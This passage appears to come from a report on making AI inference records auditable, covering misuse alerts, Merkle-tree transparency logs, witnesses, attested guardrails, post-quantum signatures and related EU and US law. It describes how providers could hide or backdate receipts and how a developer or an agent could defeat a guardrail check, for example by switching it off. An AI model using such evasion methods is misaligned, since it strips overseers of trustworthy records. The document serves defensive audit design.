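Attackers are rare, so most alerts will probably be false. Suppose a provider monitors a million accounts, ten of which belong to attackers. If its system catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about false positives. Customers can investigate an alert using their own records and can choose to share the relevant text with OpenAI if they appeal. A law firm may therefore have to reveal a client's documents to defend its account. It could disclose only the flagged passages, but OpenAI would need to verify that these were the passages the scanner had read. Salted hashes made at the time of the scan would allow OpenAI to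 check this.

Anthropic's customer-storage scheme sends flags to the customer's own staff, who already have permission to read the material. This works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. But if the customer is the attacker, Anthropic would have an alert but no text to check the customer's claim that everything is fine.

### Suspected child abuse images

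ZDR has an exception for apparent child sexual abuse material, which American law requires AI companies to report. OpenAI scans every image that customers submit, and if its classifier detects possible abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for its staff to review. The exception covers images and files, not ordinary text. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material between January and June 2026, but doesn't list how many, if any, came from ZDR customers.

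This exception complicates attestation, though few people would object to it. If OpenAI moved these requests into a TEE, it could not truthfully claim that the code has no way to export what customers send. It would have to show that an image can leave only when a particular classifier flags it. The measurements would have to cover the classifier's weights as well as the program, because an operator who could replace the classifier could export any image by flagging it.

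## Complete and tamper-evident records for auditors

An auditor has to judge how a provider handled all its exchanges, while a customer in a dispute needs evidence about only one. Even if a provider hands over a million validly signed receipts from March, it could have withheld some, or invented harmless ones in April and backdated them. The auditor therefore has to establish that no receipts are missing, that none were added later, and when each was created.

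### Why numbering the receipts is not enough

Every AIR receipt has a sequence number, but an unbroken run of numbers doesn't prove that the provider submitted every receipt. A gap may mean that receipts are missing. However, the program that writes each receipt also assigns the number, so a provider that wants to hide an exchange can give that exchange's number to the next one. The count also starts again whenever the program restarts, so an auditor could receive three unbroken runs of receipts and never learn that there was a fourth. For these reasons, Tsyrulnikov treats the number as informational only.

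Linking receipts in a hash chain makes them harder to tamper with. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes receipts that each contain the hash of the one before. If a provider deletes receipt 500, the hash inside receipt 501 matches no remaining receipt. But the provider has the signing key, so it can rewrite receipt 501 and every receipt after it. A computer can do this for a million receipts in minutes, and the new chain is as valid as the old one. The auditor can detect the change only if somebody outside the provider kept a later link from the original chain.

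### Transparency logs and Merkle trees

Websites already depend on records that outsiders can check in this way. A careless or dishonest certificate authority could certify an impostor's key as a website's. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a remedy in which authorities submit their certificates to public append-only logs, and browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks a log's signed promise to include it. Logging a certificate doesn't establish that it is legitimate, but a bank that monitors the logs can find one it never requested and ask the authority to revoke it.

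A Merkle tree makes it possible to prove that such a log contains a record without sending the whole list. The hashes of the records form the bottom row, and each number above that row is the hash of the two below it. Here is a tree for eight receipts, with a toy function in place of SHA-256. The function multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits.

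```
                   48
           42              46
       51      27      56      54
     12  45  70  31  58  26  83  15
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the receipts. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so the number above it is 51. The log operator signs and publishes the top number, called the root.

A user whose receipt has the hash 70 needs only three other numbers (31, 51 and 46) to confirm that the receipt is in the tree.

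70 and 31 give 27

51 and 27 give 42

42 and 46 give 48

The result matches the published root. If someone had altered the receipt so that its hash was 71, the same steps would end at 11. Anyone can find other numbers that lead to 48 with the toy function, but doing the equivalent with SHA-256 is infeasible.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of a million records takes 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the full list of hashes.

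A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor wrote down the root on Monday, when the log held four receipts and the root was 42. On Tuesday the log holds eight and the root is 48. The operator supplies 46, and the auditor confirms that 42 and 46 give 48. Monday's root fixed the first four receipts and is part of Tuesday's tree, so nobody has changed, removed or reordered them, and any new receipt must come after them. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but Laurie and colleagues show that 21 are enough for a million records.

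### Witnesses against split views

The operator could keep two logs, showing customers one with all their receipts and the auditor another with the embarrassing receipts removed. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency check, because nobody compares the two. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem open and conclude that users have to trust each log until they can compare what they see.

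According to transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network*, a witness is an organisation that verifies that a log is append-only and works with other witnesses to ensure that everyone sees the same version. It remembers the last root it saw, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, users check for a quorum, a minimum number of witness signatures, before they rely on an inclusion proof.

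The size of the quorum matters. With five witnesses and a quorum of two, an operator could show one version of the log to two honest witnesses and another version to two others, and both versions would pass. With a quorum of three, the two versions need six signatures from five witnesses, so at least one witness must have signed both. In general, if there are *n* witnesses and the quorum is *q*, a split view requires at least

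2*q* − *n*

dishonest witnesses. A quorum of four out of five raises the number to three.

This only works if the checking software counts witnesses correctly. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a similar counting error in sigstore-go, a library that verifies software signatures. When a user required proof from several logs, versions before 1.2.0 could count the same log more than once, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement.

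### When each record came into existence

The provider writes the time in a receipt, but it doesn't control when outside witnesses sign a root. If witnesses signed a root at noon on 3 March, every record under that root existed by then. A receipt dated March that first appears under a root from April should make an auditor suspicious. Farley suggests using Rekor, a public log associated with the Linux Foundation, as an outside source of timestamps to stop operators from backdating receipts.

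A root proves only that a record is at least as old as the root. To show that the record is no older than it claims, the receipt could include the latest witnessed root, since nobody could have known that root in advance. A receipt that contains the noon root and appears under the 12:05 root must have been created in those five minutes. AIR doesn't require receipts to contain a root or appear under one, so its receipts alone don't let a later auditor confirm when they were created. Even with both roots, the five-minute window applies only to the receipt, not to the computation.

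The deadline for logging also matters because a provider allowed to wait a month can see which customers complain before deciding which receipts to submit. Certificate log operators therefore promise to add each certificate within a fixed maximum delay.

A provider can still invent records when it first writes the log. If it adds a million harmless, made-up exchanges to a million real ones, it halves its apparent rate of violations, and every inclusion proof is still valid. An auditor could detect the fake records by comparing the log with customers' bills, or by requiring each customer's program to sign its own requests.

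### The SCITT architecture

The IETF published a general design for such logs in June 2026 as a proposed standard, which has much more standing than the Internet-Drafts for receipts. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) calls the design SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed proof of registration. It must record the admission rules in the same log so an auditor can later check whether it followed them.

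The architecture's examples concern software, such as a statement that a program passed a security scan, but the design also fits other kinds of record. An issuer with a sensitive document can register a statement about its hash without submitting the document itself. An AI provider could register AIR receipts by wrapping each one in a second signed statement, though Tsyrulnikov has not yet defined how to do this.

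SCITT cannot make a provider submit anything. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may register some statements and withhold others, and they advise people not to accept a statement without proof of registration. To follow this advice in an AI service, the user's program would have to reject or report any response whose receipt never reaches the log.

### The chance of finding an omission

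Suppose a provider gives every user a receipt but leaves one receipt in a thousand out of the log. If 3,000 randomly chosen users each look for their own, the chance that at least one finds it missing is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Even one receipt missing from the log is strong evidence against the provider if the receipt includes a signed promise to log it by a certain time. The user can then show both the promise and the log that lacks the receipt. If the promise had no deadline, the provider could say the entry was just late.

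The 95% depends on several assumptions. The users must have kept their receipts and must all see the same log, which is why witnesses matter. Somebody has to collect their complaints and act on them. The choice of users must also be independent of the choice of omissions, and a dishonest provider would try to undermine that independence by leaving out receipts for free or closed accounts.

The calculation also assumes many omissions. If the provider hides only ten receipts in a million, 3,000 random checks have a 3% chance of finding one, and it would take about 300,000 checks to reach 95%. Few people will do this by hand, but a program can check every receipt it gets. If one user in ten has such a program and the provider doesn't know which, the chance that at least one of the ten hidden receipts belongs to such a user is

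1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A user who requests a proof from a log reveals to its operator which record they care about. Laurie and colleagues recommend that websites send the proof along with the certificate. An AI provider could likewise send the proof after the response, once the receipt is in the log.

### Requests that never produced a receipt

A user who never got a receipt has nothing to look for in the log. A provider could send some requests through a server that doesn't sign anything, and its own staff could use the model without leaving a record. Customers who want receipts can refuse unsigned responses, but someone who persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon has no reason to object to a missing receipt, and a safety auditor may care most about requests like that.

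Kamimura's (2026) Internet-Draft on recording refusals links each logged attempt to an outcome and defines a completeness rule that a verifier can test. If the system logs a request before it runs the model, the provider can't drop a bad result unnoticed, because the attempt would have no outcome. Kamimura concedes that the method cannot detect a system that bypasses logging altogether.

Attested code can make such a bypass harder. A program in a TEE could withhold each response until the log has accepted its receipt, and could sign a list of all the receipts it issued at the end of each session. Tsyrulnikov mentions mandatory submission and session lists among the measures that could be added to a log. These measures cover only the machines that run the attested program, so the auditor also needs evidence that the provider has no others. Bills, power use and network traffic can show whether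 the log accounts for roughly the right volume of work, but not whether ten requests are missing.

An auditor can also plant requests, as Dragos did. It opens ordinary accounts, sends requests and later looks for them in the log. Unlike a check by users, this works even when the provider issues no receipt, because the auditor knows the requests existed. By the same arithmetic, if the provider omits one request in a thousand, 3,000 planted requests give a 95% chance of detecting it. The method fails if the provider can recognise the auditor's accounts or omits only a kind of request that the auditor never sends.

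### Disclosing one field at a time

A complete log can keep prompts private by storing only hashes. The provider can then reveal selected parts of a record when an auditor asks. Farley describes this method for records of what AI agents were allowed to do, and it would work equally well for inference receipts.

Suppose a receipt has four fields: the model version, the customer's country, the result of a safety filter and the prompt. The provider hashes each field together with its name and its own random salt, arranges the four hashes in a Merkle tree, and puts only the root in the signed receipt. To prove which model version it used, the provider reveals that field, its salt and two hashes. The auditor recomputes the root but learns nothing about the other three fields, because the salts prevent the auditor from guessing their values. Hashing the field's name prevents the provider from passing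 off "approved" in one field as the value of another.

The auditor should choose which records to open only after they are fixed in the log, and should count a refusal to open one against the provider. This conflicts with deletion, because a provider that has erased a prompt or its salt can't open that field. The provider could erase the prompts on schedule and keep the short fields, which are enough to check many rules, but the auditor would then have to accept the filter's result without seeing the text it filtered.

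### Attested code that checks the rule

If the auditor cannot see the text, a program in a TEE can check it while it is still available and sign the result. Jin, Duan and colleagues built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026). A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against rules. The system is meant to let a developer who runs an AI agent prove to users that a particular open-source guardrail checked a response, without revealing how the agent works.

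The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, where the hardware measures it. The private agent is loaded afterwards as secret data, and everything it receives or sends has to pass through the wrapper. For each response, the TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and response. Users compile the public wrapper themselves, compare its measurement with the signed one, and check the hash.

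Jin and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's Nitro with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and Loki checks factual claims against the web. The average times in milliseconds were:

| Step | Ordinary server | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 | 547 |
| Writing the response in that test | 2,050 | 2,828 |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 | 20,408 |
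| Writing the response in that test | 1,930 | 2,408 |
| Producing the attestation | none | 98 |

The individual steps took 25–38% longer in the TEE. Adding up all the steps, including attestation, gives a slowdown of about 41% with Llama Guard and 28% with Loki, which is consistent with the 34% average that Jin and colleagues report. The machine cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, mainly because everything in a Nitro enclave has to fit in memory. That comes to about $140 a month instead of $8, an increase that would matter to a hobbyist but hardly to a bank.

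The users' checks caught all 10 simulated changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the attestation and all 100 to the response. However, the guardrail, Llama Guard, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The proof would still be valid despite these mistakes, as with the mistakes of Duddu and He's monitor.

A dishonest developer can also defeat a genuine guardrail. The guardrail's code has to be public, so the developer can test misleading responses in private until one passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives false advice with a valid proof, and they warn against treating or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They also point out that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE might switch the guardrail off, and they suggest admitting only prompts, which cannot run as code.

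Another weakness of the experiment is that Llama Guard itself ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper requested Llama Guard's verdict, but not which model produced it. A stricter version would also run the guardrail model in an attested TEE.

An auditor could apply the same idea to a whole log. An attested program would read every record under a witnessed root and sign a statement such as "212 of these 1,000,000 exchanges broke rule 7". The statement would include the root, so the provider could not run the program on a favourable selection. Someone would still have to measure how often the program misjudges an exchange, and the program could not count exchanges that never reached the log.

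### How long a signature lasts

An auditor may need a receipt years after the provider signed it, and by then the signature may no longer be hard to forge. This concern became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which the American standards agency NIST designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards in several years' time, but brought the move forward to the first half of 2027.

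The US National Security Agency had warned three days earlier of discoveries that affect some systems in current use. Experts in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* said the announcements didn't mean current encryption was broken. The public cannot tell from the joint statement whether the weaknesses affect signatures, but a receipt system that has to last should still be able to survive the failure of its signature method.

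If forgers can break the signature method used on a 2026 receipt by 2031, they could create new receipts with 2026 dates and valid signatures. A valid signature would then no longer prove that a receipt is real. The holder of a real receipt would need evidence that it existed before forgery became possible.

A Merkle tree can supply that evidence because hashes, not signatures, connect the receipt to the root. The discoveries probably don't undermine those hashes, because one of NIST's post-quantum signature methods consists almost entirely of hash computations, with SHA-256 as one option, and the companies say the standards are unaffected.

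The witnesses' old signatures on the root could fail too, so the witnesses have to sign it again with a post-quantum method while the old method is still sound. If they do this in 2027, someone checking the receipt in 2031 can follow the hashes to the root and verify the new signature, which shows that the receipt existed in 2027, when its original signature was still reliable. One new signature on the root protects all million receipts below it. But signing again after forgers have broken the old method would protect their forgeries as well. The two companies have not published their findings, so providers can't work out how much time is left, which is a good reason to start now.

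Receipt formats differ in how easily they can change cryptographic methods. Birkholz and colleagues let a transparency service issue a new proof for an old statement with a new key and algorithm. The operator of a certificate log has to freeze the log and start another to change methods. AIR permits only one signature method, so changing it would require a new version of the format. Farley allows receipts with different signature methods in the same chain and recommends the post-quantum method ML-DSA-65 for new systems.

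An ML-DSA-65 signature takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for AIR's signature method, so signing every receipt with ML-DSA-65 would make a typical AIR receipt several times larger. A provider could instead sign one root for each batch of receipts and give each user a short inclusion proof.

The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If someone records a private request in 2026 and can break its encryption in 2031, signing or encrypting the request again will not protect the user. Private inference services therefore have more reason than receipt systems to upgrade their cryptography soon.

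The attestation reports may be the slowest part to change because each chip has a built-in signing key, and a software update might not be able to add a new signature method. Until providers replace such chips, auditors can put each report in a log and have the log's root signed again. This preserves old reports, but it would not make new ones trustworthy if the chip's signature method failed.

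## How existing law treats records of AI requests and responses

An auditor can demand a complete, witnessed log only if a contract or a law gives it that right. As of December 2026, the laws that apply to inference data have many rules about keeping, deleting and disclosing records, but few about proving that a record is genuine. Some of these rules conflict. For example, a court may order a company to keep a conversation that the user has a right to erase.

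### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, score people's creditworthiness, identify people from camera footage, or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Most everyday chat and coding falls outside this category, so the Act doesn't require anyone to log it.

The Act also defines "provider" in its own way, as whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system. Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring product from a software firm, and the product sends every application to a model hosted by an AI company. The software firm is the provider of the loan-scoring system and the bank is the deployer. The AI company, which returns the response, is a supplier.

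*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its daily operation. The article lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. That log must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for the loan-scoring system, so its log might comply by recording that the system scored application 4,127 at 10:15 and reported no error, without including the text of the application or the model's response.

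Article 19 of the AI Act requires the software firm to keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Baig and Kazmi, *Article 19*). The bank must do the same unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). Neither article gives the bank or the software firm a right to the AI company's own logs. The software firm can ask for access in its contract, because the Act requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

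None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a loan-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

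Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act don't require signatures, hashes or any other means of detecting later changes. Read literally, they would allow a text file that the bank's administrator can edit. Annex IV does require signatures on test logs and test reports, but this covers tests of the system, not its everyday use, and a handwritten signature would apparently be enough.

Technical standards may add some protection. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, has a clause on log protection. It builds on a draft international standard that, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), calls for access controls, secure storage and safeguards for integrity. VDE's summary doesn't mention signatures. Access controls can stop an outsider or a junior employee from changing a log, but the company that owns the log decides who gets access, so it can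 still rewrite the log.

Neither standard was final when Smith (2026) reviewed them in June in *Two standards, one architecture*. Their wording could matter more in practice than Article 12's because, under the Act, a company that follows an officially adopted European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

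The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It therefore appears to cover popular chat assistants even when they are not high-risk. A company that disobeys can be fined, but the order can't recover text the company never stored.

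### Frontier AI laws in three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. None of these duties requires a developer to log each request and response.

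A developer may still need such logs to comply. If someone uses its model in an attack, the developer can hardly write a useful report without knowing what the model was asked and how it responded. But a duty to report what happened is much looser than a duty to keep a complete record, and lets the developer decide what to store.

### Deletion under the GDPR

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, which includes many prompts. A company may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can demand erasure when the company no longer needs the data, when they withdraw the consent it relied on, or when it had no right to use the data. The company normally has one month to respond, and a data protection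 authority can order it to delete the data if it refuses.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that European or national law requires the company to keep and data needed for legal claims. Suppose the bank rejects a loan applicant, who asks for erasure two months later. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, the bank can refuse to erase the required log entries until they are six months old. But it would struggle to justify keeping the full text of the application under that duty if a reference number, the score and a few technical details were enough. It would be even harder to justify storing every prompt forever in case an auditor wants it.

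### Whether a hash is personal data

The GDPR could apply even to a log that contains only hashes, if the hashes themselves are personal data. The leading recent ruling arose from the collapse of the bank Banco Popular Español. After the collapse, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not tell from the data alone who had written them. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

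The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. It may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify its authors. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, analyses the ruling as a relative approach, in which whether data is personal can depend on who holds it.

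The same reasoning can be applied to hashes, although the judgment did not concern them. An AI company that stores the prompts, the salts and the customers' names can link every hash to a person, so the hashes are personal data for that company. A witness who sees only salted hashes and has no realistic way to get the salts probably holds no personal data. If a hash is unsalted, an outsider may be able to guess a predictable prompt, as in the insurance example, and the hash could then be personal data for the outsider too. Similarly, an encrypted request should be personal data for anyone who can decrypt it and connect it to someone, but perhaps not for a router's operator who stores it without the key and doesn't know who sent it.

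The Court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it, so a prompt can be personal data about its author even if it mentions nobody. It further held that a company's duty to inform people depends on whether the company can identify them when it collects their data. An AI company that plans to send hashes of prompts to an outside log should therefore tell its users, even if the log's operator could never identify them.

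Erasure is awkward for an append-only log because removing an entry breaks the log's proofs. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on blockchains, which have the same problem, advise against storing personal data in the chain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The safest design is probably to put only a salted hash in the log. When a user asks for erasure, the company deletes the text, the salt and the link to the account. The user can still prove what they sent if they kept a copy of the text and the salt, but the company can no longer connect the hash to anyone. The SRB judgment doesn't settle whether this counts as erasure.

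### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court in another country can make deletion harder. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for training its models on their articles. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* describes the court's May 2025 preservation order, which required OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had told it to delete. Such an order is meant to prevent evidence from disappearing before the parties have argued over who may see it.

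The order overrode OpenAI's ordinary deletion schedule for people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because their text was not stored. Never storing text therefore protects it from a court better than promising to delete it later, even if the company intends to keep its promise.

In October, the parties agreed to end the duty. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from preserving new data as of 26 September 2025 but required it to keep the data it had already preserved. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), this requirement did not cover data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to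 keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts the parties had agreed on.

OpenAI wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding that it keep a specific set of data from April to September 2025. An American who deleted a conversation that June could not assume it was gone. A conversation deleted by a user in Berlin was more likely to be gone, apparently because of where it took place rather than how private it was.

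### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. National Law Review (2026) reports that OpenAI had proposed producing a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, but then wanted to hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random selection of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business, education and API customers (developers who connect their own programs to the model). The sample therefore predates the conversations covered by the preservation order.

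OpenAI (2025) asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the orders, but he refused on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his conclusion that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. She had not yet decided whether to penalise OpenAI, as the plaintiffs had asked. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* shows that the lawsuit was still under way in the autumn.

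There is a good statistical reason to want the whole sample. Suppose 2,000 of the 20 million conversations contain long passages from newspaper articles. That is a rate of

2,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.01%

If OpenAI handed over only those 2,000, the plaintiffs couldn't calculate the rate or check whether its search had missed any. An auditor has the same problem when a company chooses which receipts to submit. A witnessed log would have helped, because the court could have drawn the sample itself from a list that OpenAI had fixed before the lawsuit. But it would not have protected users' privacy, because the lawyers would still have read their conversations.

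### Government access to stored conversations

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how investigators obtain messages from the companies that carry or store them. Investigators generally need a search warrant for the content, although the Act's wording allows weaker orders in some cases. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the content of emails. A subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval, is enough for basic details such as the customer's name, connection times and means of payment. While investigators apply for a warrant or order, they can require a company to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request.

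The Act fits AI services imperfectly. One of its main protections covers data that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company isn't authorised to access the content for other purposes. Conversations might fall outside that protection if the company's terms let it train on them. A private inference service, which can't read the content, seems to have a stronger claim to the protection.

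Private inference also changes what a warrant can produce. The company can hand over account records and encrypted requests, but it doesn't have the key to decrypt the requests. A court might try to order the company to install software that saves prompts, but a strict client would detect the change and stop sending requests, even if the order were secret. These protections don't cover the copy on the user's own computer.

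### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a businessman accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a lawyer and client, barred the government from reading them.

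Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the privilege claim. Claude is not an attorney, and the judge held that this alone defeated the claim. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was a closer question, but his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

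The judge also denied protection under the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit. He reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own.

Some commentators took the Heppner ruling to mean that using AI automatically gives up privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) considers that an overstatement, since the court applied ordinary privilege rules. The ruling leaves open a different result if a lawyer directs the client to use the AI. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected AI-assisted work product. *Warner* was a civil case, and the federal rules for civil cases expressly protect documents that a party, not just a lawyer, prepares for trial.

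Private inference would have weakened only part of the case against Heppner. If attestation had shown that Anthropic could not read, keep or disclose the conversations, the judge could not have relied on the same privacy policy to find that they were not confidential. But Claude still would not have been his lawyer, and the agents would have found the documents at his home.

It could matter more to someone who enters their lawyer's advice into an AI model. Rakoff held that if Heppner had entered privileged information, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. If Anthropic had been technically unable to read the information, it would be harder to argue that Heppner had shared it with the company, but *Heppner* does not decide that question.

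### Electronic seals in the EU

The EU's eIDAS regulation covers electronic seals, which are an organisation's counterpart to a person's signature. A court may not reject a seal as evidence merely because it is electronic, but only a "qualified" seal creates a legal presumption that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct. Anyone who disputes in court that the record is genuine then has to produce evidence against that presumption.

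A qualified seal requires a certificate from a supervised trust service and a certified device to create the seal. A receipt signed with an ordinary website key would not qualify. Neither would an AIR receipt signed with a key that a TEE created at start-up, unless the set-up met those certification rules. A court could still find such a receipt convincing after hearing from an expert, but no legal presumption would apply.

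A qualified timestamp, which is a separate service from a qualified seal, creates a presumption that the date and time it shows are accurate. The seal's presumption doesn't cover the time written in the record. A 2024 amendment added the qualified electronic ledger, whose records are presumed to be intact and in the correct chronological order. Such a ledger resembles the transparency logs described earlier, but one or more supervised trust services have to run it. Instead of paying for a seal on every response, an AI company could have its log's root sealed and timestamped once an hour. The presumptions would then clearly cover the root, but the company would have to persuade the court that the hashes connect the root to a particular receipt.

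### Authentication in American courts

The US Federal Rules of Evidence give signatures no comparable presumption. Under Rule 901, a party offering a record needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. A witness can provide this by describing the system that made the record and showing that it produces accurate results.

Since 2017, Rule 902 has often made that witness unnecessary. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can instead certify in writing that an electronic system produced the record and works accurately. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that a process of digital identification authenticated data copied from a device or file. The committee that wrote the rule expected this process to involve checking that the hashes of the original and the copy match.

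An engineer at an AI company could certify under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) that the company's software automatically records each response, and under Rule 902(14) that the file given to the court matches the one on the server. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification. A cryptographic receipt makes the certification easier to check but doesn't replace it.

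A record that meets these rules satisfies the authenticity requirement, but the judge may still exclude it for another reason, and the jury may still disbelieve it. Similarly, a Vermont statute presumes that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic but expressly does not presume that its contents are true.

### One disputed response

Suppose a tree nursery asks a farm supplier's chatbot how much weedkiller to mix into a litre of water. The chatbot recommends 50 millilitres, ten times the amount on the label, and the nursery's young trees die. The nursery sues the supplier and submits the response as evidence, along with a receipt from the AI company that ran the model. The receipt lists model X and the time 10:15.

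| Disputed fact | In an EU court, if the receipt has a qualified seal | In a US federal court, with certifications under Rule 902 |
|---|---|---|
| The text has not changed since the company signed it | presumed | matching hashes are strong evidence |
| The receipt came from the AI company | presumed | authenticated, but open to challenge |
| The company signed it at 10:15 | presumed only with a qualified timestamp | depends on evidence about the clock |
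| Model X wrote the response | not presumed | depends on evidence about the company's system |
| 50 millilitres is a safe amount | not presumed | not addressed |

If the nursery only wants to prove what the chatbot told it, a genuine receipt provides most of the evidence it needs. The response doesn't have to be correct for this purpose, and the nursery is arguing that it was wrong.

The supplier might reply that it had paid for model X, which would never have made this mistake, and that the AI company must have used a cheaper model. The receipt names model X, but the AI company chose that label. A judge could therefore accept that the company issued the receipt and nobody has altered it, but still doubt that model X wrote the response. To settle this, the parties would need the kind of evidence described earlier, such as an attested record of the weights the server loaded, and probably an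 expert to explain it.

The supplier might also ask another AI model whether 50 millilitres could have killed the trees, and offer its answer, "No", as evidence. That answer could be wrong even if it came with a signed receipt. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply if a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness and the output was the kind of opinion an expert would normally give. The judge would have to test the output by the standards for expert testimony, including whether it rests on sufficient facts and whether a reliable method was reliably applied. On the normal timetable for new rules, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

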